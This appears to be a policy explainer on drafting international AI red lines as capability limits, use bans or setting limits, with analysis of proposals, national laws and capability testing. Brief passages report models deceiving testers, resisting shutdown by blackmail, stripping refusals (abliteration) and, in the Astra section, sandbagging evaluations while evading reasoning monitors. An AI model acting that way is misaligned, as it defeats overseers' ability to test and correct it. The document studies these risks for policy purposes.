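# Should AI Red Lines Name Capabilities, Uses or Deployment Settings?

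## What an AI red line is and what it can name

An AI red line is a ban on building, using or running certain AI systems, however large their benefits might be. Most regulation permits some risk in exchange for benefits. A medicines regulator approves a drug with known side effects if it helps enough patients, and much AI law lets a firm sell a risky product after testing it and managing the risk. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the best-known campaign for red lines. The FAQ to their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) defines them as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The groups want governments to agree the limits internationally, because a company facing a strict national rule could otherwise move to a laxer country.

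People who support AI red lines often have different kinds of rule in mind. A red line can name what a system can do, what people do with it, or where and under what conditions it runs. This choice determines who has to obey the rule and what an inspector would have to look for.

### One prohibition written three ways

Almost nobody defends helping someone to make a chemical weapon, so the example shows what the drafting alone changes.

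- A *capability limit* names what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone makes it do so: "No developer may build or keep an AI system that is able to guide a person without chemistry training through making a nerve agent."
- A *use ban* names what a person, company or state does with a system: "No one may use an AI system to develop, make or obtain a chemical weapon, or attempt to do so."
- A *setting limit* names where, by whom or under what conditions a system runs (its deployment setting): "No one may run an AI system trained on advanced chemistry outside a licensed laboratory that checks its users' identity and logs their requests."

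Suppose a company builds a general-purpose assistant and gives it no special chemistry training. Its testers switch off the safeguards and find that the assistant can take a novice through the synthesis. The company switches the safeguards back on, and no customer receives that guidance. The company has broken the capability limit, probably on the day training finished. Nobody has broken the use ban, and the setting limit does not apply because its drafter had specialist systems in mind.

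Suppose someone asks a much weaker model for a nerve agent recipe and gets back nonsense. That person has broken the use ban, but the model's developer hasn't broken any of the rules. In a third case, a university posts a specialist chemistry model online to help drug researchers, and nobody has tested it for weapons work. The university has broken the setting limit. It may also have broken the capability limit, but nobody will know until someone runs the tests.

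A setting limit fits a little awkwardly with the phrase "under any circumstances", since a setting is a circumstance. The prohibition is absolute but applies only inside that setting. This may be why the usual division into uses and behaviours has no separate category for settings, although they still appear in the wording of red lines. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight colleagues included a rule against AI systems physically attacking people in their list of possible red lines, with a possible exception for "explicitly authorized contexts such as regulated military applications". With that exception, whether an attack breaches the rule depends on where the system runs and by whose authority.

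### What a system could do and what it does

Russell and colleagues divide red lines into two groups. Unacceptable uses are things people do with AI, such as the kinds of video surveillance that the European Union's AI Act restricts. Unacceptable behaviours are actions that an AI system must not take, even to fulfil a legitimate request. Behaviour here means what a system actually does, with or without an instruction. Their example is an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that spies on people through webcams because the footage would help it finish a job.

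The organisers of the *Global Call* use the same pair of words, but their FAQ explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. The difference is large enough to produce different laws, as self-replication shows. Russell and colleagues would forbid AI systems to create copies of themselves autonomously. An earlier group of scientists wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and help. An agent might have access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to a rented server, and be able to copy itself across, but never have done so. That agent would comply with Russell and colleagues' rule but break the one in the IDAIS statement.

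Rules on capability and rules on behaviour also need different evidence. One logged incident proves both the behaviour and the capability. A log with no incidents proves much less about capability, because users may never have asked a question that would reveal it. Testers have to search for the capability, and models can fool them. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that frontier models (the most advanced ones) can deceive humans and recognise when they are being tested. This is a problem for behaviour rules too, because a model that behaves well during a test may not do so afterwards.

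A firm can comply with a behaviour rule by training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring its traffic. The capability stays in the weights, however, and anyone who obtains them may be able to strip out the refusals. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which AI companies signed in Paris in November 2026, acknowledges this risk, known to engineers as abliteration. Refusals and filters do not satisfy a capability limit. The firm must avoid building the capability or find a way to remove it, which is expensive when drug research uses the same chemistry.

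The choice between capability limits and behaviour rules depends mostly on how far one trusts safeguards to hold. Someone who trusts them will see a capability limit as a ban on useful systems that have hurt nobody. Sceptics will reply that a behaviour rule is broken only once the behaviour has occurred, and that even one breach involving a nerve agent may be unacceptable. Russell and colleagues try to reconcile these positions while keeping behaviour rules. They want design requirements before deployment as well as penalties afterwards, and say a worthwhile red line should demand safeguards well beyond simple output filters.

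### Who has asked for red lines

The IDAIS statement came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Its five red lines take different forms. The lines on self-replication, cyberattacks and deception are capability limits, because they forbid a system to be "able to" do something. The line on power seeking is a behaviour rule, under which no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. The line on weapons concerns a system's effect on people, namely whether it would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. Applying it would require comparing what a person achieves with the system and without it.

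The scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

The *Global Call* followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. Its organisers count more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates and 11 former heads of state and ministers, along with more than 90 organisations. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign lists examples but endorses none of them, and leaves the definitions to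 scientists and diplomats.

The organisers report that participants in six workshops across five countries repeatedly raised the same six areas of concern, including help with weapons of mass destruction and the safety of children. People who attend workshops on red lines are not a random sample, and agreeing on an area is easier than agreeing on what to restrict within it. Two delegations can both want a red line on cyberattacks while one means a limit on capabilities and the other means a ban on certain uses.

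The deadline will almost certainly be missed. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling on states to start discussing a framework for AI risks, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He leaves office at the end of December.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments and UN officials wrote a lot about AI in the second half of 2026, but very little of it names a limit specific enough to violate.

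The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027. The UN describes the forum's purpose as discussion and the sharing of good practice, so it does not make rules. But the year's most specific proposal was made there, when Guterres asked countries to adopt an AI Child Safety Pledge. Johnson reported that, under the pledge, no company should let its AI generate sexual images of children, which is a behaviour rule with a clear breach. The pledge would also set a setting limit by stopping companies from deploying any system that children can reach unless it has child-specific testing and independent oversight.

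Guterres was equally specific about weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council on 24 November that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. For frontier models, he asked for "common baselines" without saying what they should be. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the day before, at a summit in Barbados, he gave states a year to develop a framework with independent oversight.

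Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, shows the same split. In the *Volker Türk opening statement* (2026) to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, he backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. He also asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to unite around "agreed red lines" for advanced systems, but he didn't list any. His rough criterion was that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. This infers a capability from a behaviour. Because a weak model can attempt blackmail and a very powerful one may never try it, a drafter would have to decide whether the red line covers the capability or the behaviour.

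*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) came closest to a capability limit. In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text sets no threshold, and the consequence of crossing one would be a meeting of states.

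The Paris Call of 9 November is a declaration by states and companies. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six states and ten companies. The list on Government.nl a day later includes three more states, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States or China. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training. These duties are useful, but the declaration bans no capability, use or setting. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, which co-manages the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

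Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: AI that does what people want and that people can correct, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. None of these yet forbids an act or system, as a red line would, although the government's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards.

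The United States is the largest obstacle to a treaty. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". Only the "globalist" wording would leave room for strict American rules. Trump did say in the same speech that AI has "bad elements" which need careful management. His main step so far has been a September agreement with AI executives, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mostly self-regulation. China's president, Xi Jinping, instead called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi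 calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Governments negotiate and sign a text, each state ratifies it through its own constitutional procedure, and the treaty usually enters into force once enough states have done so. Companies are not parties to the treaty, but are bound by the law that their own state then passes, a step that lawyers call national implementation. The legislature makes the forbidden act an offence, names a regulator and sets penalties. The organisers of the *Global Call* picture this arrangement for AI, with national regulators that would license and audit advanced systems and, above them, an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check compliance independently. Companies signed the Paris Call without any of these steps, but their signatures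 did not make any act an offence.

The treaty does not bind states that stay out, or their firms at home. The organisers point to the Mine Ban Treaty as proof that a coalition can write binding law while the largest military powers refuse to join. The comparison is weaker for AI because a few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems. The IDAIS scientists proposed getting round this by making access to global markets depend on whether a country's domestic rules meet the common standard, as judged by an international audit. That would put pressure on firms that sell abroad, but it would do little about systems that a firm trains and runs only on its own premises. Capability limits are the form of red line most concerned with such systems.

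### Three tests for a draft

Russell and colleagues propose that a good red line is clear, that everyone can see why what it prohibits is unacceptable, and that it applies across contexts, countries and times. The second property is a reason to have a line at all, while the other two affect how to draft it. Universality covers two problems, and solving one often doesn't solve the other, since a rule can suit every country today and be obsolete in three years. Drafters can therefore test whether a line is clear, whether it applies across contexts and countries, and whether it will still apply as time passes.

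The first test is enforcement: whether someone other than the developer or user could discover a breach, and whether anyone could then act on it. Lawyers call it verification when outsiders gather evidence of a breach. The ban on using AI for help with chemical weapons is hard to enforce if the user runs a downloaded model on a private computer, because nobody else sees the request.

The second is stability, or whether the words will still cover the same things once the technology has changed. Definitional drift occurs when a rule's coverage changes while its wording stays the same. The IDAIS line on weapons is vulnerable to this because it depends on a system "substantially" increasing what people can do, and that comparison shifts as other tools improve. A model that breaks the rule today might comply in two years merely because everyone has something similar by then.

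The third is adoption, meaning whether legislatures in very different legal systems could write the line into law and whether their courts would then decide the same case the same way. Russell and colleagues concede that some of their candidates would fail. Countries define defamation differently, and they protect different groups from discrimination. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to judge even within one country, because its effectiveness depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. A court would have to decide whether a paragraph of chemistry that is useless to a novice but decisive for a trained chemist crosses the line.

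## Sorting a proposal by what it forbids

Campaigners and diplomats rarely say whether a proposed red line limits a capability, bans a use or restricts a deployment setting, and its heading can mislead. Four questions about the wording are usually enough to tell which it does.

1. What is the verb? "Develop" and "train" suggest a capability limit, "use" and "generate" a use ban, and "deploy", "release" and "run" a setting limit. The object of the verb matters too, since a ban on deploying any system "capable of" something is partly a capability limit.
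2. Whom does it bind? It may be a developer, a company that offers the system to the public, a user or a state.
3. When does the breach happen? It may come at the end of training, on the day of release, or when somebody does something with the system.
4. What evidence would prove it? A capability limit needs test results, a setting limit needs proof of where or how the system ran, and a use ban needs a record of what somebody did.

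If the answers point to different forms, the proposal is mixed, and the drafter can either split it or accept that a regulator will have to prove every part. The question about timing reveals the most problems, because a drafter who can't say on what day a breach would occur has usually combined two rules.

### The Global Call's ten examples

The FAQ to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists ten examples, the first six under uses and the last four under behaviours. Sorting them by the four questions gives different groups.

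| Example | What it would forbid | Who breaches it, and when | Evidence | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | A state, on delegating | Command procedures, usually secret | Use ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Armed forces, on deployment | How operators control the weapon | Use ban with a setting condition |
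| Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | An authority or firm, on first use | Records of the programme | Use ban |
| Human impersonation | Using or deploying AI that passes for human without disclosure | The deployer, when a user is fooled | Conversation logs | Behaviour rule |
| Children's safety | Using AI to make sexual abuse material or to help manipulate minors | A user or provider, when it happens | The material or the logs | Use ban, plus testing duties for child-facing systems |
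| Superhuman persuasion | Deploying AI that out-persuades experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations | Unclear | Persuasion tests and campaign records | Capability joined to use |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | The developer, on release | Capability tests and release terms | Setting limit with a capability trigger |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop them | The deployer, on deployment | Tests of how much the system helps | Capability limit that starts at deployment |
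| Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without authorisation | The developer, once the ability exists | Capability tests | Capability limit |
| Termination | Developing AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | The developer, on building it | Shutdown tests | Ban on a missing safeguard |

The persuasion example has no clear date of breach because it requires both a highly persuasive system and its use for manipulation. Someone who sent personalised falsehoods to ten million voters using a mediocre model would not breach it. Nor would a company that deployed a superhumanly persuasive assistant, until a customer misused it, so the company's guilt would depend on what someone else later did. Two separate rules would work better: a ban on manipulating large populations with any AI system, and a limit on systems that pass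 an agreed test of persuasion. Only the limit would have to wait for the test, so the ban could start immediately.

The cyber example is listed under behaviours, but the phrase "uncontrolled release" makes it a setting limit. A company could build an agent able to shut down a power grid, keep it on its own servers and comply. The organisers add that the line should cover at least mass phishing and similar scams that novices could run, attacks on well-defended infrastructure in which AI handles every stage, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. All three are attacks, so a court could not tell whether the breach occurs when the company releases the agent or when somebody attacks with it. The comparison with patching could also cause definitional drift, since the same agent could become lawful as defenders speed up.

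The termination principle concerns something the system lacks. Read literally, it covers a weak chatbot with no off switch but not an extremely powerful system with a reliable one. How it would treat a model that people can download is unclear and depends on whether "system" means one copy or all of them, since the developer can stop its own copy but nobody can recall the others. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, the organisers describe the principle, which comes from the 2018 *Universal Guidelines for AI*, as an obligation to shut a system down once people can no longer ensure control. That obligation binds the operator, who breaches it by failing to act, whereas a ban on development binds the builder, who may have breached it years earlier.

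The weapons and self-replication examples have smaller faults. The organisers would ban deploying systems that "violate the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions", but only states can violate those treaties. In the self-replication example, "without explicit human authorization" could refer to the system copying itself or to the developer building it. In the second case, the rule is closer to a licensing requirement than a capability limit.

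The organisers offer these examples only as illustrations, so loose drafting is forgivable. It matters more that only the examples on self-replication and termination would bind a company that never deployed anything.

### Proposals that name an activity in development

Some proposals restrict something developers do while building AI, rather than a capability, a use or a deployment setting. The main example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued by the civil society groups CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect on 24 September during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. The statement commits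 CeSIA and The Future Society to a specific limit, which they had avoided in the *Global Call*.

A capability limit would not quite cover this activity. A model that can do AI research might spend all its time on chemistry, and a company might automate its research with many specialised systems, none of which could do the whole job alone. One could call the proposal a use ban in which the developer is the user. The full title of *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement by the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, refers to limiting "the use of recursive self improvement". That label is defensible, but this use leaves different evidence from most others. It has no customer or immediate victim, and the public may see nothing until the company releases the resulting model. An inspector would need the company's computing logs and research records, and would have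 to judge how much of the work people still did.

The statement only partly answers the four questions. Its verb is "limit", which falls short of a ban. The line would bind AI companies, and a company would breach it by crossing a threshold. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify, but they don't say what it should measure. If it measured what models can do, the proposal would become a capability limit. It could instead measure the share of research that AI performs or how fast models improve, and a company might pass one of these tests while failing another.

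The groups are more specific about enforcement. They want an independent authority that can make developers show that their most capable systems, including those used only inside the company, meet safety requirements. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish what they find. Companies would have to report and investigate serious incidents, and governments would prepare an international response that includes ways of shutting systems down. Enforcing this line requires access to internal systems, because a rule that applied only from release would miss the activity.

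More than 1,300 developers, together with corporate leaders, share this worry. They warned on 29 July that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development. Such tools could help enforce a red line, but the request does not set one.

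An open letter from the Future of Life Institute would prohibit a product of AI development, superintelligence, rather than a process. More than 50,000 people endorsed the prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. This is a capability limit, but it has to apply before the capability exists, because the ban has failed once a system is superintelligent. If a company breaches the ban as soon as it starts trying to build such a system, an inspector has to judge the company's intentions or predict what an unfinished model will become.

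Both proposals are also provisional. The civil society groups would lift their limit once self-improvement is safe, and the letter's signatories would lift theirs once there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support. A treaty would have to specify who decides whether these conditions have been met.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Legislatures mostly write rules about uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They define middle powers as jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but host no frontier AI company. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks.

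The researchers read laws, guidance, national strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents that either define general-purpose AI or respond to its particular risks, and generally made one record for each relevant section. For about four fifths of the records, a language model helped find passages and propose codes, and a researcher checked each against the original. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

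The coding scheme sorts prohibitions by target. A capability prohibition restricts what a system can do, a use prohibition restricts its application or deployment context, and an outcome prohibition bans a harmful result regardless of design or intent. Schwab and colleagues rejected the simpler division into uses and behaviours because legislatures regulate what people and firms do, so almost every law would have fallen on one side. Their use category therefore includes many rules that limit deployment settings.

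Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 90 target uses, 24 target capabilities and 13 target outcomes. About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions (roughly five). The gap is smaller for detection, with about half of the use prohibitions and two fifths of the capability prohibitions including a way to detect a breach. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

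The difference in legal force partly reflects who wrote the rules. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the use prohibitions. The EU, whose bans are mostly conditional, uses wording such as "shall not" in 28 of its 29 prohibitions, and Brazil does so in 12 of 14. The Emirates have ten of the capability prohibitions, Australia has six and India has three, and these countries mostly write "should". Japan and Taiwan tend to write that a firm "must" take certain precautions, so a firm that takes them complies even if the harm still occurs. A drafter sorting a proposal should therefore check the auxiliary verb, such as "shall", "must" or "should", as well as the main verb.

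Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 56% don't address who would notice a breach, and only about eight name a monitor other than the regulated party. Among the 39 absolute bans, the closest match to a red line, 27 name no way of detecting a breach. Many of the absolute bans are in criminal statutes, which, like laws against theft, rely on complaints and ordinary policing. The omission is more worrying for a ban on a dangerous capability, because there may be no victim to complain.

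The texts can differ widely on a single risk, such as loss of control. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch, which resembles the termination principle. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, which is in effect a limit on the deployment setting. An agent with a working kill switch could still violate them by taking such an action without approval. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when developers should not proceed, which makes it a rule about development. Schwab and colleagues found no threshold or trigger that any two of the four share.

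There are several reasons to be cautious about these counts. The study is a working paper, and one of its five authors works at The Future Society. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions don't represent the world as a whole. They left out the United States and China, where most of the developers that a capability limit would bind are based. They also left out defence rules and most voluntary company commitments, where many capability thresholds appear. A legislature that divides its laws into more sections also gets more records. The researchers coded only the texts, and a document that looks weak on paper may work like law in practice. For example, a Japanese expert told them that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

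### Why national law and the international debate differ

Even allowing for those limits, a ratio of nearly four use prohibitions to each capability prohibition is too large to dismiss. Schwab and colleagues attribute it to existing law. National prohibitions cluster in manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where a statute often already forbids the conduct, identifies who must obey and provides enforcement, so lawmakers can cover the AI version by amending it. Dangerous capabilities have no such statute, and a country without a frontier developer has little power over how companies train models. It has more power over the firms that deploy AI, the platforms that carry its output and the agencies that buy it.

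International campaigners worry more about irreversible harms. A capability limit is attractive for these harms because testers can look for the capability before release, whereas a use ban usually takes effect after someone has misused the system. The national prohibitions therefore overlap with the campaigners' agenda less than the shared vocabulary suggests. Only 43% of the 127 prohibitions fall within the six areas of concern from the *Global Call* workshops. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. The share rises to 54% when the prohibitions are compared with a list from another expert meeting, the Athens Roundtable, mainly because that list includes human rights and justice.

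Schwab and colleagues describe the campaign as built around capability categories. That description fits the campaign's subjects better than its wording, since eight of its ten examples apply only when someone releases, deploys, uses or delegates to a system. Negotiators could draft a line on weapons or cyberattacks as a condition of deployment, which national regulators already know how to enforce. But developers could still build the same system and run it in-house, where any recursive self-improvement would take place.

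## Writing a limit on capabilities

A capability limit can apply to a system that its developer never releases. It is also the hardest kind of red line to write, because nobody can see an ability until something prompts the system to use it. Even for a ban on any system "able to guide a person without chemistry training through making a nerve agent", the drafter has to specify exactly which ability the rule covers, what to compare it with, how to test for it and what score breaks the rule. The drafter also has to set a margin for error, decide who runs the tests and choose a consequence for the developer.

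AI companies have had more practice than governments at writing limits on capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained an early set of capability thresholds, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it. Both are company policies rather than laws, but a treaty drafter would face most of the same choices.

### The ability and the comparison

"Able to guide a person" could mean answering a student's questions or running a robotic laboratory. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework separates these abilities. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical", the top level, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle on its own once someone connects it to equipment.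 A model could have one of these abilities without the others, so a red line that names only help for people with basic training would miss a system that helps only experts.

The drafter also has to decide whether the line covers the model alone or the model with tools attached. OpenAI's top level for hacking refers to a "tool-augmented" model. Including tools is safer, since a customer can usually attach ones that the developer never tried.

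Some abilities are hard to name in a red line because hardly anyone can test for them. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can measure it. It does not closely track nuclear weapons capabilities, partly because the necessary knowledge is classified. But diplomats might well want the first red line to cover nuclear weapons.

Every such line also needs a baseline for comparison, because even a chemistry textbook or a search engine helps a novice a little. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry counts only the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. Its thresholds for AI research use 2024 as the baseline. A fixed date keeps the line's meaning from shifting over time, as the meaning of the IDAIS line on weapons could. But it also makes the comparison artificial, because by 2030 testers will struggle to find novices who work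 as people did in 2021.

The person a limit names matters just as much. In 2023, OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training. A limit that mentions only people "without chemistry training" would not cover help that only a second-year student could use.

A few comparisons can only be made after a model has crossed the limit. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second measure a lagging indicator. It may help confirm what has happened, but a developer could break a prohibition based on it months before anyone could prove the breach.

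### The test and the pass mark

Testers will not ask students to make a nerve agent, so they measure proxies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes several. For one, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. In each question, something had gone wrong and the model had to explain why. Twelve other experts answered the same questions, and OpenAI set the pass mark at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer.

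A threshold based on human performance is easy to understand, but this one depends heavily on the top two or three scores from a dozen experts. With a different dozen, it could have been several points higher or lower.

When there is no human score to copy, the passing score is closer to an educated guess. In one test for the Critical level in biology, the model predicts how mutations change a protein's function, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI set the passing score at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI admits that such scores are difficult to set. It also treats the task as only a proxy for some of the skills needed to design a dangerous pathogen, so passing would not prove that a model could design one.

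Ideally, governments would first agree on the highest acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack, and experts would work back from that to a limit on a model's test score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on how to do this. The EU's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

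Tests also stop being informative when models become too good at them, and OpenAI has retired two hacking tests for this reason. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in browser software into attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that remembering material from training had helped. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A treaty that named a specific test could be out of date within a year, while one that referred to "an agreed test" would let whoever maintains the test decide where the limit lies in practice.

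Chance causes errors even in a perfect test. Suppose the tasks are independent and a system crosses the line if it succeeds on at least half of them. A model with a true success rate of 45% should stay under the line, and one with a true rate of 55% should cross it.

| Test | 45% model crosses by luck | 55% model stays under by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 20 successes needed to cross | 32% | 21% |
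| 400 tasks, 200 needed | 2.5% | 2% |
| 40 tasks, 16 needed | 79% | 2% |

With 40 tasks, the test misses the more dangerous model about one time in five. If the developer could take the test three times with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the test would miss the model about half the time. A rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance. With 400 tasks, the test would rarely miss the model, but expert questions are expensive to write, and real tasks resemble one another, so 400 of them provide less information than the 400 independent tasks assumed here.

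### Allowing for what a test misses

Chance can raise or lower a model's score, but most other testing errors make the model look weaker than it is. Testers may not find the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring out an ability. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It tries to get closer to the model's full ability by testing at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and with versions of the model that almost never refuse.

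A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to do badly in evaluations without being noticed, it could evade monitors that read its written reasoning. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, but a developer that wanted a low score could give the same instruction. That is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own results.

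The simplest way to add a margin is to lower the pass mark. If the test requires 16 successes instead of 20, as in the table's last row, it misses the 55% model only about 2% of the time, but it also wrongly flags the 45% model about 80% of the time. Developers can probably accept frequent false alarms if an alarm means more testing, but not if it means deleting the model.

Models also improve between tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, scores on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% with a newer model that November. An annual test could miss the whole change. In 2023, OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations whenever effective computation, which adjusts for better algorithms, more than doubled.

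### Who runs the test and what crossing triggers

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff run the tests, an internal safety group reviews the results and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised independent audits of the scores. The 2025 version is weaker because OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". For Astra, it had the nonprofit SecureBio test the model's abilities in biology and the firm Irregular test its abilities in hacking, but OpenAI still decided which levels Astra had reached. A treaty would need to give that decision to someone other than the developer, with enough access to check which levels a model has reached.

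The consequence of crossing a capability limit can range from a report to a duty to add safeguards, a halt in training or the deletion of the model. If the limit bans building a capability, a developer may break it by accident and learn of the breach only from a test, because testers can't examine an ability until the system has it. Drafters can reduce this problem with two thresholds. At the lower one, training stops until an authority permits it to continue, and the higher one is the ban itself. OpenAI also uses two levels, but both lead to safeguards, which must be in place before release at the High level and during development as well at the Critical level.

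### Computation as a stand-in

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before it starts, but not what the model will be able to do. Two laws therefore set thresholds based on computation. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26. Neither threshold is a red line, because a developer that crosses it may continue but must take on duties such as assessing risks and publishing a safety framework.

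A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times its parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Engineers can do this calculation when they plan a training run and choose the model's size to stay under the threshold, much as chipmakers have designed products around export controls.

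Better algorithms make training computation a weaker proxy for capability. Suppose new methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the European threshold of 10^25, though it would be just as dangerous. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more small developers and harmless models.

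The laws also miss capabilities gained through computation at run time, because they count only the computation that goes into making the model. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts. With 100 independent attempts and a way to check which ones worked, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one working attack, with no extra training. Models that reason at length before answering also benefit from more computation at run time. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before.

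OpenAI uses computation thresholds only where the law does. They appear in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, but not in its Preparedness Framework. The same division seems sensible for a treaty, which could use computation thresholds to decide which developers have to register and submit to testing, as the IDAIS scientists proposed. Computation is too loosely connected to danger to define what the treaty forbids.

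### What companies promised in Seoul

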